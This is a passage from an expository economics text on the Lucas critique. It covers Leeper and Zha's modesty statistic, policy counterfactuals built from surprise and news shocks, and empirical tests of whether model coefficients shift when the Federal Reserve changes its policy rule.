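Regime 1: g(t) = 0.0013 + 0.75 × g(t−1) + 0.0019 × ε(t)

Regime 2: g(t) = 0.0030 + 0.60 × g(t−1) + 0.0024 × ε(t)

Average growth is 6.4 percent a year under Regime 1 and 9.4 percent under Regime 2. Here the slow push of case A raises prices by 19 percent and output by 4 percent, yet people's beliefs do not change.

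Every month of case A is slightly better evidence for Regime 1 than for Regime 2, even though money growth climbs to about 13 percent a year, well above the average of either regime. High growth fades faster under Regime 2, where ρ is 0.60. If Regime 2 were in force, people would expect growth to drop back towards 9.4 percent, but month after month it doesn't. Regime 2 also has larger shocks, which spread its predictions over a wider range and make any particular outcome near the centre less likely.

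In case B, beliefs do change quickly, and output rises by more than 10 percent in the short run. The expectations-formation effects are still tiny, because a firm's forecast of future money barely changes when it switches its belief from one regime to the other. So a policy forecast can stay accurate either because people don't notice a change of regime or because they notice it but have little reason to act differently.

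These results are more relevant to the United States, since Leeper and Zha chose the far-apart regimes to make their logic visible. But the results don't show that the critique is unimportant everywhere, because the public in the model has only two rules to choose from and knows the details of both. In case A with the close regimes, people see four years of unusually fast money growth and still believe they are in Regime 1 because the only alternative fits even worse. Real people might begin to suspect a third rule that fits better. Leeper and Zha say a third regime would not change their point in case B, because the public's doubts are brief. That reply does not apply to case A, where the unusual growth lasts for years.

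### The modesty statistic

An adviser who can't model beliefs can still ask whether an intervention would look unusual under the current regime. The modesty statistic answers this by dividing the direct effect by its usual standard deviation:

modesty statistic = direct effect ÷ √[C(0)² + C(1)² + … + C(K−1)²]

The denominator follows from the assumption that policy shocks are independent and have a variance of 1. In normal times, the direct effect after K months is the sum of these shocks, each multiplied by its own C(s), so its variance is the sum of the squared C(s) values. This variance leaves out oil shocks, harvests and everything else that moves prices or output. If policy follows its usual pattern, the statistic has a standard normal distribution and lies outside the range from −2 to 2 about one time in twenty.

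The table already gives the direct effects in these units, so they are the modesty statistics for each case. The idea resembles an "implausibility index" that Sims had devised with Thomas Doan and Robert Litterman for reduced-form forecasts.

A shortcut shows what drives the statistic. Suppose that every shock has the same permanent effect c, however long ago it occurred. A constant shock of e for K months then has a direct effect of c × e × K, and the usual standard deviation is c × √K. Dividing one by the other gives

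modesty statistic = e × √K

For case A this is 0.667 × √48, or about 4.6, close to the 4.53 that Leeper and Zha report for prices. For case C it is 2.3, and they report 2.07. With e = 1 and K = 12, the same formula gives the earlier figure of about 3.5 for Sims's run of quarterly rises.

The square root makes persistence matter. Chance shocks partly cancel, so their usual total grows only with the square root of time, while shocks in the same direction add up in full. By this formula, a monthly shock of two-thirds reaches the warning level of 2 after nine months, and a shock of one-third reaches it after 36. In case A, belief in Regime 1 is still about 0.82 after nine months, so an adviser who keeps recalculating would have a warning well before most of the public changed its mind.

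However, the shortcut gives 4.6 for both case A and case B. It assumes that all effects are permanent and equal, so only the total matters, and both totals are 32. Timing matters in the full calculation because a shock's effect on prices builds up over time while its effect on output fades.

Suppose the effect of a shock on prices is 1 in the month it occurs, 2 a month later and 3 the month after that. A shock of 1 in each of three months has a direct effect of 6 by the third month. The usual standard deviation is √(1 + 4 + 9), or 3.74, so the statistic is 6/3.74, or 1.6. If the central bank instead delivers a single shock of 3 in the first month, the direct effect is 3 × 3 = 9 and the statistic rises to 2.4. For a variable on which the effect fades from 3 to 2 to 1, the same early shock has a direct effect of only 3 × 1 = 3, and the statistic is 0.8. Case B follows this pattern. After four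 years, its four early shocks have had their full effect on prices, and the statistic for prices is 5.34. Almost none of their effect on output is left, and the statistic for output is 0.22.

An intervention can therefore be modest for one variable or horizon and immodest for another. The adviser has to choose the variable, the horizon and the sample before applying the test. If the sample includes two regimes by mistake, policy shocks will probably look larger and more varied than they are under the current regime, and an intervention that should raise a warning may seem normal.

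### How the test can mislead

A high value of the statistic does not show that the forecast will fail. The price figure is higher for case B than for case A, but the expectations-formation effect on prices is only 0.04. Cases A and D have identical statistics, although the effect on output is about three times as large in A. When the regimes are close together, the statistic is 4.54 even though beliefs do not change. The formula uses only the behaviour of policy and the economy under the current regime, so it contains no information about which other regimes people have in mind, how different those are or how long they last. Expectations-formation effects depend on all three.

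For this reason, Leeper and Zha call a high value a necessary but not a sufficient condition for the critique to matter. The statistic can be high even when the critique does not matter, but a low value should mean that the forecast is safe. Their 2003 paper counts an intervention as modest if the statistic is "not close to 2", whereas a 2002 working-paper version set the limit at exactly 2. The looser wording suits this kind of measure, because Case C, at 2.07 for prices, would fail the strict test even though its expectations-formation effect on prices is only 0.16.

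Even a low modesty statistic is reassuring only if the public starts out confident that the current regime is in force. In case E of the working paper, policy is in Regime 1 and the adviser knows it, but the public initially gives Regime 1 a probability of only 0.02. The central bank adds shocks of just 0.2 a month for four years. With the far-apart regimes, the modesty statistics are 1.30 for prices and 1.04 for output, too low to flag the intervention as immodest, yet the expectations-formation effect on output is −2.01.

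Output suffers in case E because firms start out expecting much more money than the central bank will supply, and so set prices too high. Low money growth gradually changes their minds, but after four years they still think Regime 2 more likely. Some of this output would be lost even without an intervention, because the adviser's baseline assumes firms are more confident in Regime 1 than they are. When Leeper and Zha set the public's initial confidence in Regime 1 at 0.98 instead, the same shocks had a nearly seven times smaller effect on output. With the close regimes, the effect on output was only −0.10, even though people reversed their beliefs completely.

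Case E could arise straight after case A. Four years of shocks have persuaded the public that Regime 2 is in force, while the adviser has recorded the same shocks as 48 deviations within Regime 1. If the adviser now starts a new forecast and examines only the next intervention, the test leaves out the shocks that have already changed the public's beliefs. Leeper and Zha's remedy is to estimate the policy shocks of the preceding years and check whether they formed a pattern that might already have changed people's minds. They did this themselves for US policy, and they warned against reading the statistic without looking at that pattern. This is sensible advice, and it means that the test can't be reduced to one number and a cutoff.

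### Small, anticipated, or expected in kind

Later economists often describe modest interventions as small ones. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, credit Leeper and Zha with arguing that forecasts of this kind are valid if the intervention is small enough, but add that the horizon should not be too long. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes a standard defence that limits the method to interventions that are small compared with typical disturbances.

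The size of the shocks alone is a poor guide to whether an intervention is modest. The shocks in case A are two-thirds of a standard deviation, smaller than about half of all ordinary monthly shocks, but a long enough run of them makes the forecast badly wrong when the regimes are far apart. The shocks in case B are twelve times as large but do little lasting harm to the forecast. The 2024 paper notes that people may see a persistent intervention as a systematic change of policy, and recommends that researchers report both the size and the persistence of the shocks their scenarios require. Kitagawa and Martinalli are similarly cautious about their own exercise for US interest rates, which needed large surprises for several quarters in a row.

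The effects of a modest intervention need not be small. In the simulations with close regimes, one standard deviation of direct effects is about 4 percent on the price level and a little over 1 percent on output (the reported 19 and 4 percent, divided by their statistics). An intervention with a statistic of 1.5 would pass the test and still move prices by about 6 percent.

Modest interventions are also unanticipated. The adviser chooses the sequence of shocks, but Leeper and Zha assume that "private agents treat it as random". Kitagawa and Martinalli explain that a central bank with a particular path in mind decides on it privately, and every step takes people by surprise. The formula for direct effects depends on this because each C(s) measures what a surprise has done in the past. If people knew at the outset that a shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation would arrive every month for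 four years, firms would start raising prices in the first month, and adding up the effects of 48 separate surprises would give the wrong answer.

People do expect shocks of roughly this type from time to time, but they don't anticipate the date or size of each one. Leeper and Zha (1999) called this "business as usual" in an early version of their paper. For example, if a central bank raises its interest rate by a quarter point at a meeting where most people expected no change, the increase surprises them, but central banks often make changes of that kind.

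Announcing an action does not necessarily make it expected in kind. If a government announces two years ahead that it will abolish its central bank, the abolition will surprise nobody when it happens, but past data contain no record of how people behave when they expect it. Tax changes that a finance minister announces in every annual budget are expected in kind, and data from earlier budgets already include people's reactions to such announcements. Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, therefore applied the modesty test to interest-rate paths that a central bank announces in advance. In his summary, an intervention is modest if people judge its effects to be similar enough to those they usually see under the current regime.

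Leeper and Zha's model has no announcements. They had in mind a sceptical public that pays more attention to what the central bank does than to what its officials say, so its beliefs can change only as fast as evidence from money growth accumulates. A credible announcement of a new regime could change beliefs in a day, before the central bank had delivered any shocks and while the modesty statistic was still zero. Leeper and Zha note in the 2002 working paper that such an announcement might produce large expectations-formation effects alongside small direct ones, but they do not pursue the point.

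## When a change is announced or built into the rule

Leeper and Zha's method imposes a new policy path through a new surprise in each period, while people continue to expect the usual rule. This assumption is reasonable for a few months of unusual policy. But a central bank that adopts a new rule will depart from its old one whenever the two rules imply different policy, often in the same direction for years, and people surprised that often should notice the change.

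### Oil prices and the Federal Reserve

This weakness matters in a dispute about the US recessions that followed jumps in oil prices in the 1970s and 1980s. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tended to raise interest rates when oil prices rose, so either the oil prices or the higher rates could have caused the recessions. In *Systematic Monetary Policy and the Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, Bernanke, Gertler and Watson (1997) used a VAR to separate the two. They estimated the usual effects of an oil shock, then recalculated them without the Fed's response. They concluded that the Fed's tightening caused a substantial part of the recessions, although their margins of error were large. If they were right, a different monetary policy could have prevented much of the lost output.

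Researchers who used VARs had mostly studied policy shocks, partly to avoid the Lucas critique. But these shocks explain only part of what happens to the economy. Hoover and Jordá (2001), in *Measuring Systematic Monetary Policy*, put the share at 0.8 to 31 percent one year ahead, depending on the period, and regarded even these figures as upper limits. Economists who wanted to know the effects of monetary policy therefore also had to study its regular response to events. Hoover and Jordá pointed out that changing this response in a VAR brings the critique back, since a different response to oil prices, for example, is a different rule. They preferred to use past changes of regime to estimate how many people form rational expectations and how many follow rules of thumb.

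An invented example shows what can go wrong. An oil shock lowers output by 1 percent in each of two quarters. Output falls by a further 0.5 percent for each percentage point that the interest rate is above normal, and by another 0.5 percent for each point that people expect it to be above normal next quarter. The central bank usually responds by raising its rate by 2 points for both quarters and then returning it to normal. An economist wants to know what would happen if the bank ignored oil prices.

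| Policy | Change in rate, quarters 1 / 2 | Change people expect for quarter 2 | Output, quarters 1 / 2 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 2 / 2 | 2 | −3 / −2 |
| A surprise in each quarter | 0 / 0 | 2 | −2 / −1 |
| New rule, understood from the start | 0 / 0 | 0 | −1 / −1 |

With repeated surprises, the rate follows the same path as it would under the new rule. But first-quarter output is 1 percent lower than it would be under that rule, because people still expect the bank to raise its rate in the second quarter. The economist would conclude that ignoring oil prices saves 1 percent of output in the first quarter, when it saves 2 percent. The error can also go the other way, as in Leeper and Zha's case A, where the predicted boom did not happen.

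If an oil shock pushed the usual rule towards higher rates for two years, the bank would have to surprise people with a low rate for eight quarters running. If surprises are equally likely in either direction, the chance of eight low surprises in a row is 1 in 256.

Hamilton and Herrera (2004), in *Oil Shocks and Aggregate Macroeconomic Behavior*, doubted that the Fed could have carried out the policy. It would have required an overnight interest rate 9 percentage points below its 1974 values, and they thought it unlikely that creating more money could have pushed the rate down that far. The data contained no precedent for such a large departure sustained through the whole episode, so an economist couldn't assume that people would treat it as a run of ordinary shocks. Bernanke and his colleagues later acknowledged this point.

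Hamilton and Herrera's other objection concerns lag length, not expectations. The 1997 VAR used shorter lags than earlier studies had, and they argued that this was the main reason it found a smaller effect of oil on output. In a working-paper version, Herrera and Hamilton (2001) reported that, with the longer lags they thought the data supported, even the proposed policy would not have averted a downturn. This problem would arise even if nobody noticed that policy had changed, so the dispute does not show how large the expectations-formation effects would have been.

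### Building a new rule from past news

In the example, the surprise method goes wrong because it changes the rate in the second quarter without changing what people expect in the first. McKay and Wolf (2021), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, correct this with news shocks, which are departures from the rule that people learn about before they happen. A central bank creates one if it hints in January that it will cut rates in June, even though its usual rule implies no cut.

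The economist first estimates what the oil shock does under the usual rule, which is the first row of the table, and then estimates the effects of at least two policy shocks that move the interest rate along different paths. Suppose shock A is an ordinary surprise that cuts the rate by 1 point in the first quarter only. Past data show that it raises output by 0.5 percent in that quarter and has no effect in the next. Shock B cuts the rate by half a point in the first quarter and 1 point in the second, and people learn of both cuts at the start. It raises output by 0.75 percent in the first quarter and 0.5 percent in the second.

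The economist now looks for the mixture of shocks that cancels the usual response of 2 points in both quarters. If a and b are the sizes of the two shocks, then

a + 0.5 × b = 2 (first quarter)

b = 2 (second quarter)

so a is 1 and b is 2. Together the shocks raise output by 2 percent in the first quarter (0.5 + 2 × 0.75) and by 1 percent in the second (2 × 0.5). Adding these effects to the losses of 3 and 2 percent under the usual rule leaves a loss of 1 percent in each quarter. This is the correct answer for the new rule, and the economist found it without knowing how much of the effect on output came from current rates and how much from expected ones.

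Both shocks arrive at the starting date. From then on, people expect the rate to match what the new rule would prescribe, and it does. In McKay and Wolf's terms, the rule holds in expectation as well as in outcome.

Most rules tie the interest rate to something that policy itself affects. Suppose the new rule sets the rate at φ times inflation. Any policy shock that the economist adds will change both, so the sizes of the shocks have to satisfy

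usual rate + effect of shocks on rate = φ × (usual inflation + effect of shocks on inflation)

in every period. "Usual" here means the response to the oil shock under the old rule. The economist can estimate everything in this equation from data collected under that rule, apart from the sizes of the shocks, and solves for those. Two periods give two equations and require two different shocks. Twenty periods would require twenty.

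McKay and Wolf tested the idea in a model economy where they could calculate the right answer directly. The original rule set the interest rate at 1.5 times inflation. The new rule moved the rate gradually and also responded to output. When they imposed the new rule through one surprise after another, the surprises stayed large for the whole first year and the predictions for output and inflation were wrong. Adding news about the next period brought the predictions closer to the right answer, and adding news about every future period made them match it.

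### What the method assumes

One of the two main assumptions behind McKay and Wolf's method is that policy affects people's decisions only through the path they expect for the policy instrument. If households expect an interest rate of 4 percent next year, they behave the same way whether a rule or a one-off decision produces it. This is why economists can use past policy shocks to estimate the effects of a new rule. The assumption holds in many models of monetary policy, including some where households differ in wealth or do not form fully rational expectations.

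It fails if people treat a policy action as evidence about something they can't see. Suppose a central bank knows more about the economy than the public does, and households take a rate cut as a sign that a recession is coming. Their interpretation depends on the rule, because a bank that cuts rates only in emergencies sends a different signal from one that cuts them often. Households can therefore behave differently under two rules that produce the same expected path for the interest rate.

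The other assumption is linearity, which means that a cut of 2 points has exactly twice the effect of a cut of 1 point, a rise has the opposite effect of a cut, and neither effect depends on whether the economy is in a boom or a slump. McKay and Wolf therefore apply the method to rules for smoothing out booms and recessions. They consider it poorly suited to policies that alter the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target.

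They also assume that people understand the new rule perfectly from the first day. The method is therefore robust to the Lucas critique when a change of rule is clear and credible, but it does not cover cases where people take several years to learn the new rule, as in Leeper and Zha's simulations, or where they doubt the announcement.

Expectations also have to matter. McKay and Wolf note that if people did not look ahead at all, the old method would give the right answer with a single type of shock. In the oil example, if output depended only on the current interest rate, the second and third rows of the table would be identical.

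### Too few shocks to learn from

Economists do not have twenty well-measured types of monetary news. In their main application, McKay and Wolf use two series of policy shocks from earlier research, one with a fairly short-lived effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect. They can't satisfy twenty equations with two shocks, so they choose the mixture that comes closest to satisfying all of them, much as a regression line is fitted to a scatter of points. The remaining gap shows how far the simulated policy is from the rule they wanted to study.

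They applied this to a shock that temporarily depresses investment, and tried five alternative rules for US monetary policy. The method worked fairly well for four of them, but not for a rule that holds the interest rate constant, as in the oil dispute. Even with the best mixture of shocks, the rate fell well below the constant path, especially in the first few quarters. They could hold it almost constant by allowing moderate surprises later, but this brings back part of the problem the method was meant to solve. The results for the other four rules were good partly because the investment shock fades quickly. A longer-lasting disturbance would require evidence about policy much further ahead.

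For such cases, Caravello, McKay and Wolf's *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* (2023) combines the method with structural models, which explicitly describe how households and firms make decisions. It uses a VAR to estimate the effects of a short-lived change in interest rates, fits several models to those estimates, and then uses the models to predict the effects of longer-lasting changes. The models have to describe only how policy affects the economy, not what causes recessions or how the central bank has behaved in the past.

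All the models closely fitted the evidence on short-lived changes. Two standard models, one where households differ in income and wealth and one where they don't, also made similar predictions about lasting changes. But in versions where people pay less attention to the distant future, expected future policy had a much weaker effect on the present.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the question. Caravello and colleagues estimated that, without a lower limit on interest rates, a central bank pursuing stable prices and full employment would have cut them to about −4 percent in the Great Recession. Evidence on short-lived changes was nearly enough to settle that answer, but not enough to settle what policy could have done about the inflation that began to rise in 2021. In the standard models, the Fed could have reduced inflation by announcing its future policy, without lowering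 output in the short run. In the models with less attentive people, announcements were much less effective. Both kinds of model fitted the same evidence on short-lived changes, so the data could not show which prediction to trust.

### Surprises and announcements in 2006

Kitagawa and Martinalli compare the two approaches on the same decision. At the start of 2006, a policymaker must choose a path for the US interest rate over the next eight quarters to keep output at its normal level and inflation at 2 percent. The policymaker has only the data available at the end of 2005, when the rate was 3.98 percent. The policymaker can either carry out the path through a surprise each quarter or announce the expected path at the start. After an announcement, the central bank still responds to later events in its usual way.

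They also compare two ways of choosing the path. The plug-in method treats the estimated effects of policy as exact. The Bayes method averages over the range of effects consistent with the data, so it relies less on effects that the data measure poorly.

With a surprise in each quarter, both methods produce recommended rates much higher than those the Fed set. The plug-in path is erratic, climbing to 15.2 percent in the second quarter, falling for three quarters and then reaching 16.2 percent in the seventh. The Bayes path is smoother but also repeatedly requires large surprises. Kitagawa and Martinalli doubt that the public would keep treating these as unexpected. When they add a penalty for abrupt changes in the interest rate, the surprises shrink, and with a strong enough penalty the two methods produce nearly the same path, somewhat above the actual one. The modest-intervention argument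 is easier to defend for that path, but the penalty changes the policymaker's goal.

When the policymaker announces the path instead, the Bayes method still recommends higher rates than the Fed set in all eight quarters, though the increase is smaller. The plug-in method now recommends a rise in the first quarter but rates below 3 percent from the fourth quarter on, which is looser than actual policy.

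This reversal is weak evidence that announcing a policy changes which policy is best. The announced path depends on three series of shocks, and the plug-in method relies mostly on one of them. In this sample, that series oddly implies that lower interest rates reduce output. The Fed also rarely gave pure guidance about future rates before 2006, so the data reveal little about how people respond to it. Since the Bayes method gives similar advice in both cases, much of the reversal probably comes from poor measurement.

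The policymaker therefore has to choose between two flawed forecasts. One treats the plan as a series of surprises, but the plan needs so many that people would probably stop being surprised. The other treats it as an announcement, which has to surprise people only once but has effects that are harder to estimate.

### When people believe an announcement

An announcement can also fail because the government has a reason to break its word. Suppose a central bank promises to keep interest rates low next year so that people will spend more now. Once they have spent more, the bank may prefer to raise rates, and people who foresee this will discount the promise. Kitagawa and Martinalli point out that this time-consistency problem doesn't arise when policy works through surprises, because the bank hasn't promised anything.

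The effect of the investment subsidy from the first section depends heavily on what firms believe about it. Suppose the government sets the subsidy 9 points above its usual level instead of 10. If firms see this as an ordinary shock, extra investment is 16.2 million dollars, as the old coefficient of 1.8 predicts.

But the government might present the same cut as the first step towards the rule under which subsidies fade faster, with r = 0.5. If every firm believes this, extra investment is only 9 million, although the cut's size and modesty statistic are unchanged.

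If the firms that believe the announcement account for only a tenth of this investment, the total is about 15.5 million and the old forecast is less than 5 percent too high. Sims expected this kind of doubt wherever governments often announce reforms and then drop them. But if the subsidy begins to fade faster, the doubters will gradually change their minds, and the forecast will go wrong later instead of on the day of the announcement.

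## What the record of monetary policy shows

The Fed has made many policy decisions and, by most accounts, has changed its rule at least once, so economists can compare the theory with what happened. Leeper and Zha began with decisions from the 1990s. They estimated a VAR on monthly US data from January 1959 to September 1998. Its six variables are output, consumer prices, unemployment, the M2 money stock, commodity prices and the federal funds rate, the overnight rate the Fed uses as its instrument. To separate policy from the public's response, they assumed the Fed reacts within the month only to money and commodity prices, because it doesn't yet have that month's figures for the other variables.

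In this VAR, a surprise tightening keeps the funds rate above its starting level for about eight months. Output falls after a short delay, and consumer prices fall after about a year. Lower inflation then brings lower interest rates, so the funds rate is well below its starting level after 18 months.

### A tightening in October 1990

When the Fed's rate-setting committee met on 2 October 1990, its members did not know that a recession had begun in July. They expected a mild downturn and then a quick return to moderate growth. Events in the Middle East had also made them worry about oil prices and inflation. The committee left policy unchanged but leaned towards lower rates. Three members objected to this leaning, and another wanted to cut rates immediately.

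Leeper and Zha took the data available in September and compared two paths for the next four months. On the actual path, the funds rate was 8.11 percent in October and fell to 6.91 percent by January. On a hypothetical tighter path, it rises to 8.70 percent in October and then stays at 8.95 percent through January. The tighter path requires policy shocks of 2.3, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.9 standard deviations. After four years, its modesty statistics are −0.69 for output, −1.49 for prices and 0.04 for unemployment, so the test gives no warning. But the change of path has large effects on the forecast:

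| Outcome | Probability, actual path | Probability, tighter path |
|---|---|---|
| Recession in 1991 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Inflation below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Low inflation, with a recession in at least one year from 1991 to 1993 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Higher inflation, with no recession | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Here a recession is a calendar year in which output falls, and "low inflation" means below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993. The tightening nearly doubles the chance of a recession in 1991 and makes low inflation much more likely. The committee was arguing about this sort of trade-off, and a modest intervention was enough to change it.

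The tightening looks more ordinary over a four-year horizon because the statistic then compares four months of shocks with four years of normal variation. With shocks that add up to 5.9, the earlier shortcut gives about 3.0 after the first four months, 1.5 at the end of 1991 and 0.9 after four years. The shortcut is rough, but it suggests that people might have found the tightening strange while it was happening. As in case B of the simulations, the forecast is less trustworthy for the first few months than for later years.

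Nobody can check the forecast for the tighter path, because the Fed didn't take it. The forecast for the actual path was not especially good. It gave a probability of only 0.47 that inflation would be below 5.5 percent in 1992, and inflation fell to 3 percent. Ordinary shocks or a change in beliefs could have caused that miss, and the modesty statistic doesn't show which.

### Raising rates in 1994, or never moving them

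At the start of 1994, the federal funds rate had been close to 3 percent for a year. Leeper and Zha compared holding it there until May with the Fed's actual path, which reached 4.01 percent. In their VAR, holding the rate would have let inflation climb above 3.5 percent in 1996 and 1997, while the actual path lowered projected inflation with little loss of output. By April, three more months of data had worsened the inflation outlook. Pausing at 3.75 percent would then have let inflation drift towards 3.5 to 4 percent, while the Fed's further increases, to 4.47 percent in August, brought the projection below 3 percent through 1997.

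All four options were modest, with statistics between −0.54 and 0.23. The funds rate rose by one percentage point from January to May, but the policy shocks behind the rise were only 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.1 standard deviations, because the Fed's usual response to events accounted for part of the increase. Leeper and Zha also checked whether earlier shocks had already changed people's beliefs by January 1994, and found no sign that they had.

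Their example of an immodest policy is holding the interest rate constant. Central banks often publish forecasts that assume a constant rate, and the Bank of England was doing so in 2000 for horizons of more than two years. If the Fed had held the funds rate at its September 1990 level of 8.20 percent for four years, the modesty statistics would have been −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment.

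These figures are so extreme because the Fed normally lowers the funds rate when the economy weakens and inflation falls, and a constant rate departs further from that pattern every year. Holding the rate at 8.20 percent would have required tightening shocks that averaged 1.5 standard deviations in the third year and more than 2 in the fourth. Each shock would also have lowered inflation and eventually pulled the funds rate down, so the Fed would have needed more tightening to hold it steady. The actual rate had fallen to about 3 percent by early 1993. A forecaster who assumes "no change in policy" therefore has to specify whether the interest rate or the rule for setting it stays the same.

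### Looking for breaks after a change of rule

These calculations rely on a VAR whose coefficients stayed the same for nearly forty years. During that time, the Fed changed its operating procedures in October 1979 under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, and inflation fell in the 1980s. If the Lucas critique mattered much in practice, economists would expect to find a break in the coefficients around then.

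Leeper and Zha re-estimated their VAR on four periods: the full sample, the years up to September 1979, the years up to the end of 1982, and the full sample without October 1979 to December 1982. The effects of a policy shock were qualitatively similar in all four. They concluded that policy had either stayed in one regime since 1959 or moved between regimes too similar to distinguish in the data. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all four samples include January 1959 to September 1979 and none covers only the years after 1982. A later change could therefore be obscured by the early data.

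In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular relationships.

Many of these studies used a test of "super exogeneity". The researcher looks for a period when the process that generates policy changed, then checks whether the equation for the public's behaviour changed too. If the equation didn't change, its coefficients apparently do not depend on the policy rule. The econometricians Carlo Favero and David Hendry applied this test to the demand for money in the United Kingdom. They found a break in the process for the money supply, but could fit a single money-demand equation to the whole period. The equation included expected inflation, so a change in the money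 supply process should have affected it.

This evidence counts against the critique only if the test would have detected a real break. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this with a business cycle model in which the critique was quantitatively important, and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, objected that models of this type reproduce the economy's movements poorly, and that Lindé's policy rules set the money supply, which was an unclear guide to policy for much of the postwar period. These are reasonable objections to using Lindé's model to judge the size of the critique's effects, but they do not show that the test is reliable, since it missed an effect known to be present in the model.

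### Do models with expectations hold up better?

Lucas's followers expected models to be more stable if they described people's decisions and expectations explicitly. Such models are supposed to have "deep" parameters, which represent tastes and technology and do not change with policy. Estrella and Fuhrer tested this in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999), using US data from 1966 to 1997.

Their backward-looking model predicts inflation from past inflation and the output gap, which is the difference between output and its normal level. It predicts the output gap from its own past and from past interest rates, adjusted for inflation. In their forward-looking model, inflation depends on the inflation that people expect next quarter, and output depends on the output that they expect next quarter. They compared how well each model fitted the data when its coefficients had to stay the same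 after a change of policy and when they were free to differ. The table shows the probability of a difference in fit at least as large as the one they found, if the coefficients had really been constant:

| Model | One break, in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One break, at the most likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
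| Forward-looking, with persistent disturbances | 0.0015 | 0.013 | under 0.001 |

When Estrella and Fuhrer tested the models for stability using break dates from the Fed's history, the backward-looking model passed and both forward-looking models failed. The Lucas critique would lead us to expect the opposite. But when they searched the data for the most likely break date, they rejected the stability of the backward-looking model too, with a break in the second quarter of 1983. It still failed much less severely than the other models.

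The forward-looking models could have failed even if people do consider the future, because a model can include expectations and still misdescribe how people form them or act on them. When estimated one equation at a time, the forward-looking version explained almost none of the variation in inflation and output, while the backward-looking version explained more than 80 percent. Estrella and Fuhrer rejected the stability of the simpler forward-looking model only because of its constant terms. The average levels of inflation and the output gap had shifted, but they couldn't reject the stability of the other coefficients. They concluded that economists should test every model for stability before using it for policy, whether or not it has deep parameters.

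### How a new rule can leave old coefficients almost unchanged

Rudebusch wanted to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Estimates of the Fed's rule change a lot over time. John Taylor, for example, estimated that the Fed raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. Yet backward-looking equations often pass stability tests.

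A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Output depends partly on the interest rates that people expect, so the share of an output gap that survives from one period to the next depends on the policy rule. With Rudebusch's values for an economy where people are moderately forward-looking, this share is

persistence = [0.855 − 0.007 × (g_π − 1)] ÷ [0.905 + 0.05 × g_y]

The central bank raises its rate by g_π points for each point of inflation and by g_y points for each point of the output gap. Suppose a new rule raises g_π from 1.1 to 2.5 and g_y from 0.5 to 1. These are large changes, but persistence falls only from 0.92 to 0.88.

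The coefficient depends on the rule, as Lucas said it would, but only weakly, because the formula multiplies g_π by 0.007 and g_y by 0.05. These multipliers are small because interest rates have little effect on output and because people give expected rates only part of the weight. If people were forward-looking to a degree that Rudebusch considers implausible, the same new rule would cut persistence from 0.65 to 0.37.

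For his main experiment, Rudebusch simulated economies with a fuller model based on US data. Each simulation covers 240 quarters, with one estimated Fed rule for the first half and a later one for the second half. He used three pairs of rules and three forward-looking models, and assumed that people understood the new rule as soon as it began. He then fitted backward-looking equations to the simulated data and used the standard Chow test to check whether their coefficients had changed at the midpoint. He repeated each simulation 5,000 times.

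The test is designed to give a false positive in 5 percent of samples that contain no break. For a typical combination of rules and model, it detected a break in 6 percent of samples, although the Lucas critique applied in every simulation. The highest rate for any combination was 15.8 percent. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45 percent.

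Rudebusch argued that this result arose mainly because the estimated coefficients changed little from one rule to another, rather than because the test was weak. The forecasts they implied were also similar. In his simulations, someone who kept using the old equations would usually have made only a small error.

However, two of his choices reduced the chance of finding a break. He left out constant terms, which would have captured the effect of a lower inflation target. He also set the Fed's early response to inflation at 1.1 rather than Taylor's estimate of 0.81, because his method requires a stable economy under each rule and a response below 1 makes his model unstable. This made the early Fed look more like a central bank that controls inflation than the estimates suggest.

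### The case for a break in the early 1980s

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, concluded that the critique mattered for the Fed's change of policy. In their model, the Fed of the 1970s raises its interest rate by only 0.4 points, with a delay, for each point of inflation. If people come to expect higher inflation, the interest rate rises by less than inflation does. Borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms and people spend more, which can produce the inflation they expected. Economists call this indeterminacy, because many paths for inflation are consistent with the same rule. After 1979, the Fed in the model responds strongly enough to leave only one path.

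This change of rule makes inflation and output much less volatile, so it changes the variance of the errors in a backward-looking equation as well as the coefficients. The usual tests for a break in the coefficients assume that the variance stays the same. Lubik and Surico found in simulations that this false assumption can keep the tests from detecting a real break. Once they allowed the variance to fall, they found breaks both in the simulated data and in US data from before and after the Fed's change of policy.

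This is the strongest evidence discussed here that the critique matters in practice, and it concerns one of the most important changes of policy rule in the postwar US. But a break in an equation at about the time of a policy change does not prove that expectations caused the break. Lubik and Surico's simulations show that policy could have made the economy calmer, but milder shocks might also have done so. The dispute with Rudebusch is also partly about how bad policy was in the 1970s. Moving to a strong response from 0.4 is a larger change than moving to one from 1.1, and it changes what kinds of inflation are possible.

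### Farmer's explanation

Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, also relied on indeterminacy, but used it to explain why relationships might stay stable when policy changes. He took Favero and Hendry's result for UK money demand as given, while noting that other economists disputed it. Favero and Hendry had blamed the assumption of rational expectations, but Farmer argued that the equation could survive a change of policy rule even if people were fully rational.

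In his example, today's price level depends on the money supply and on the price level that people expect next period:

p(t) = a × E[p(t+1)] + b × m(t)

m(t+1) = μ × m(t) + shock

Both variables are in logarithms, and μ describes the policy rule. If a × μ is less than 1, there is only one stable solution, which is

p(t) = b ÷ (1 − a × μ) × m(t)

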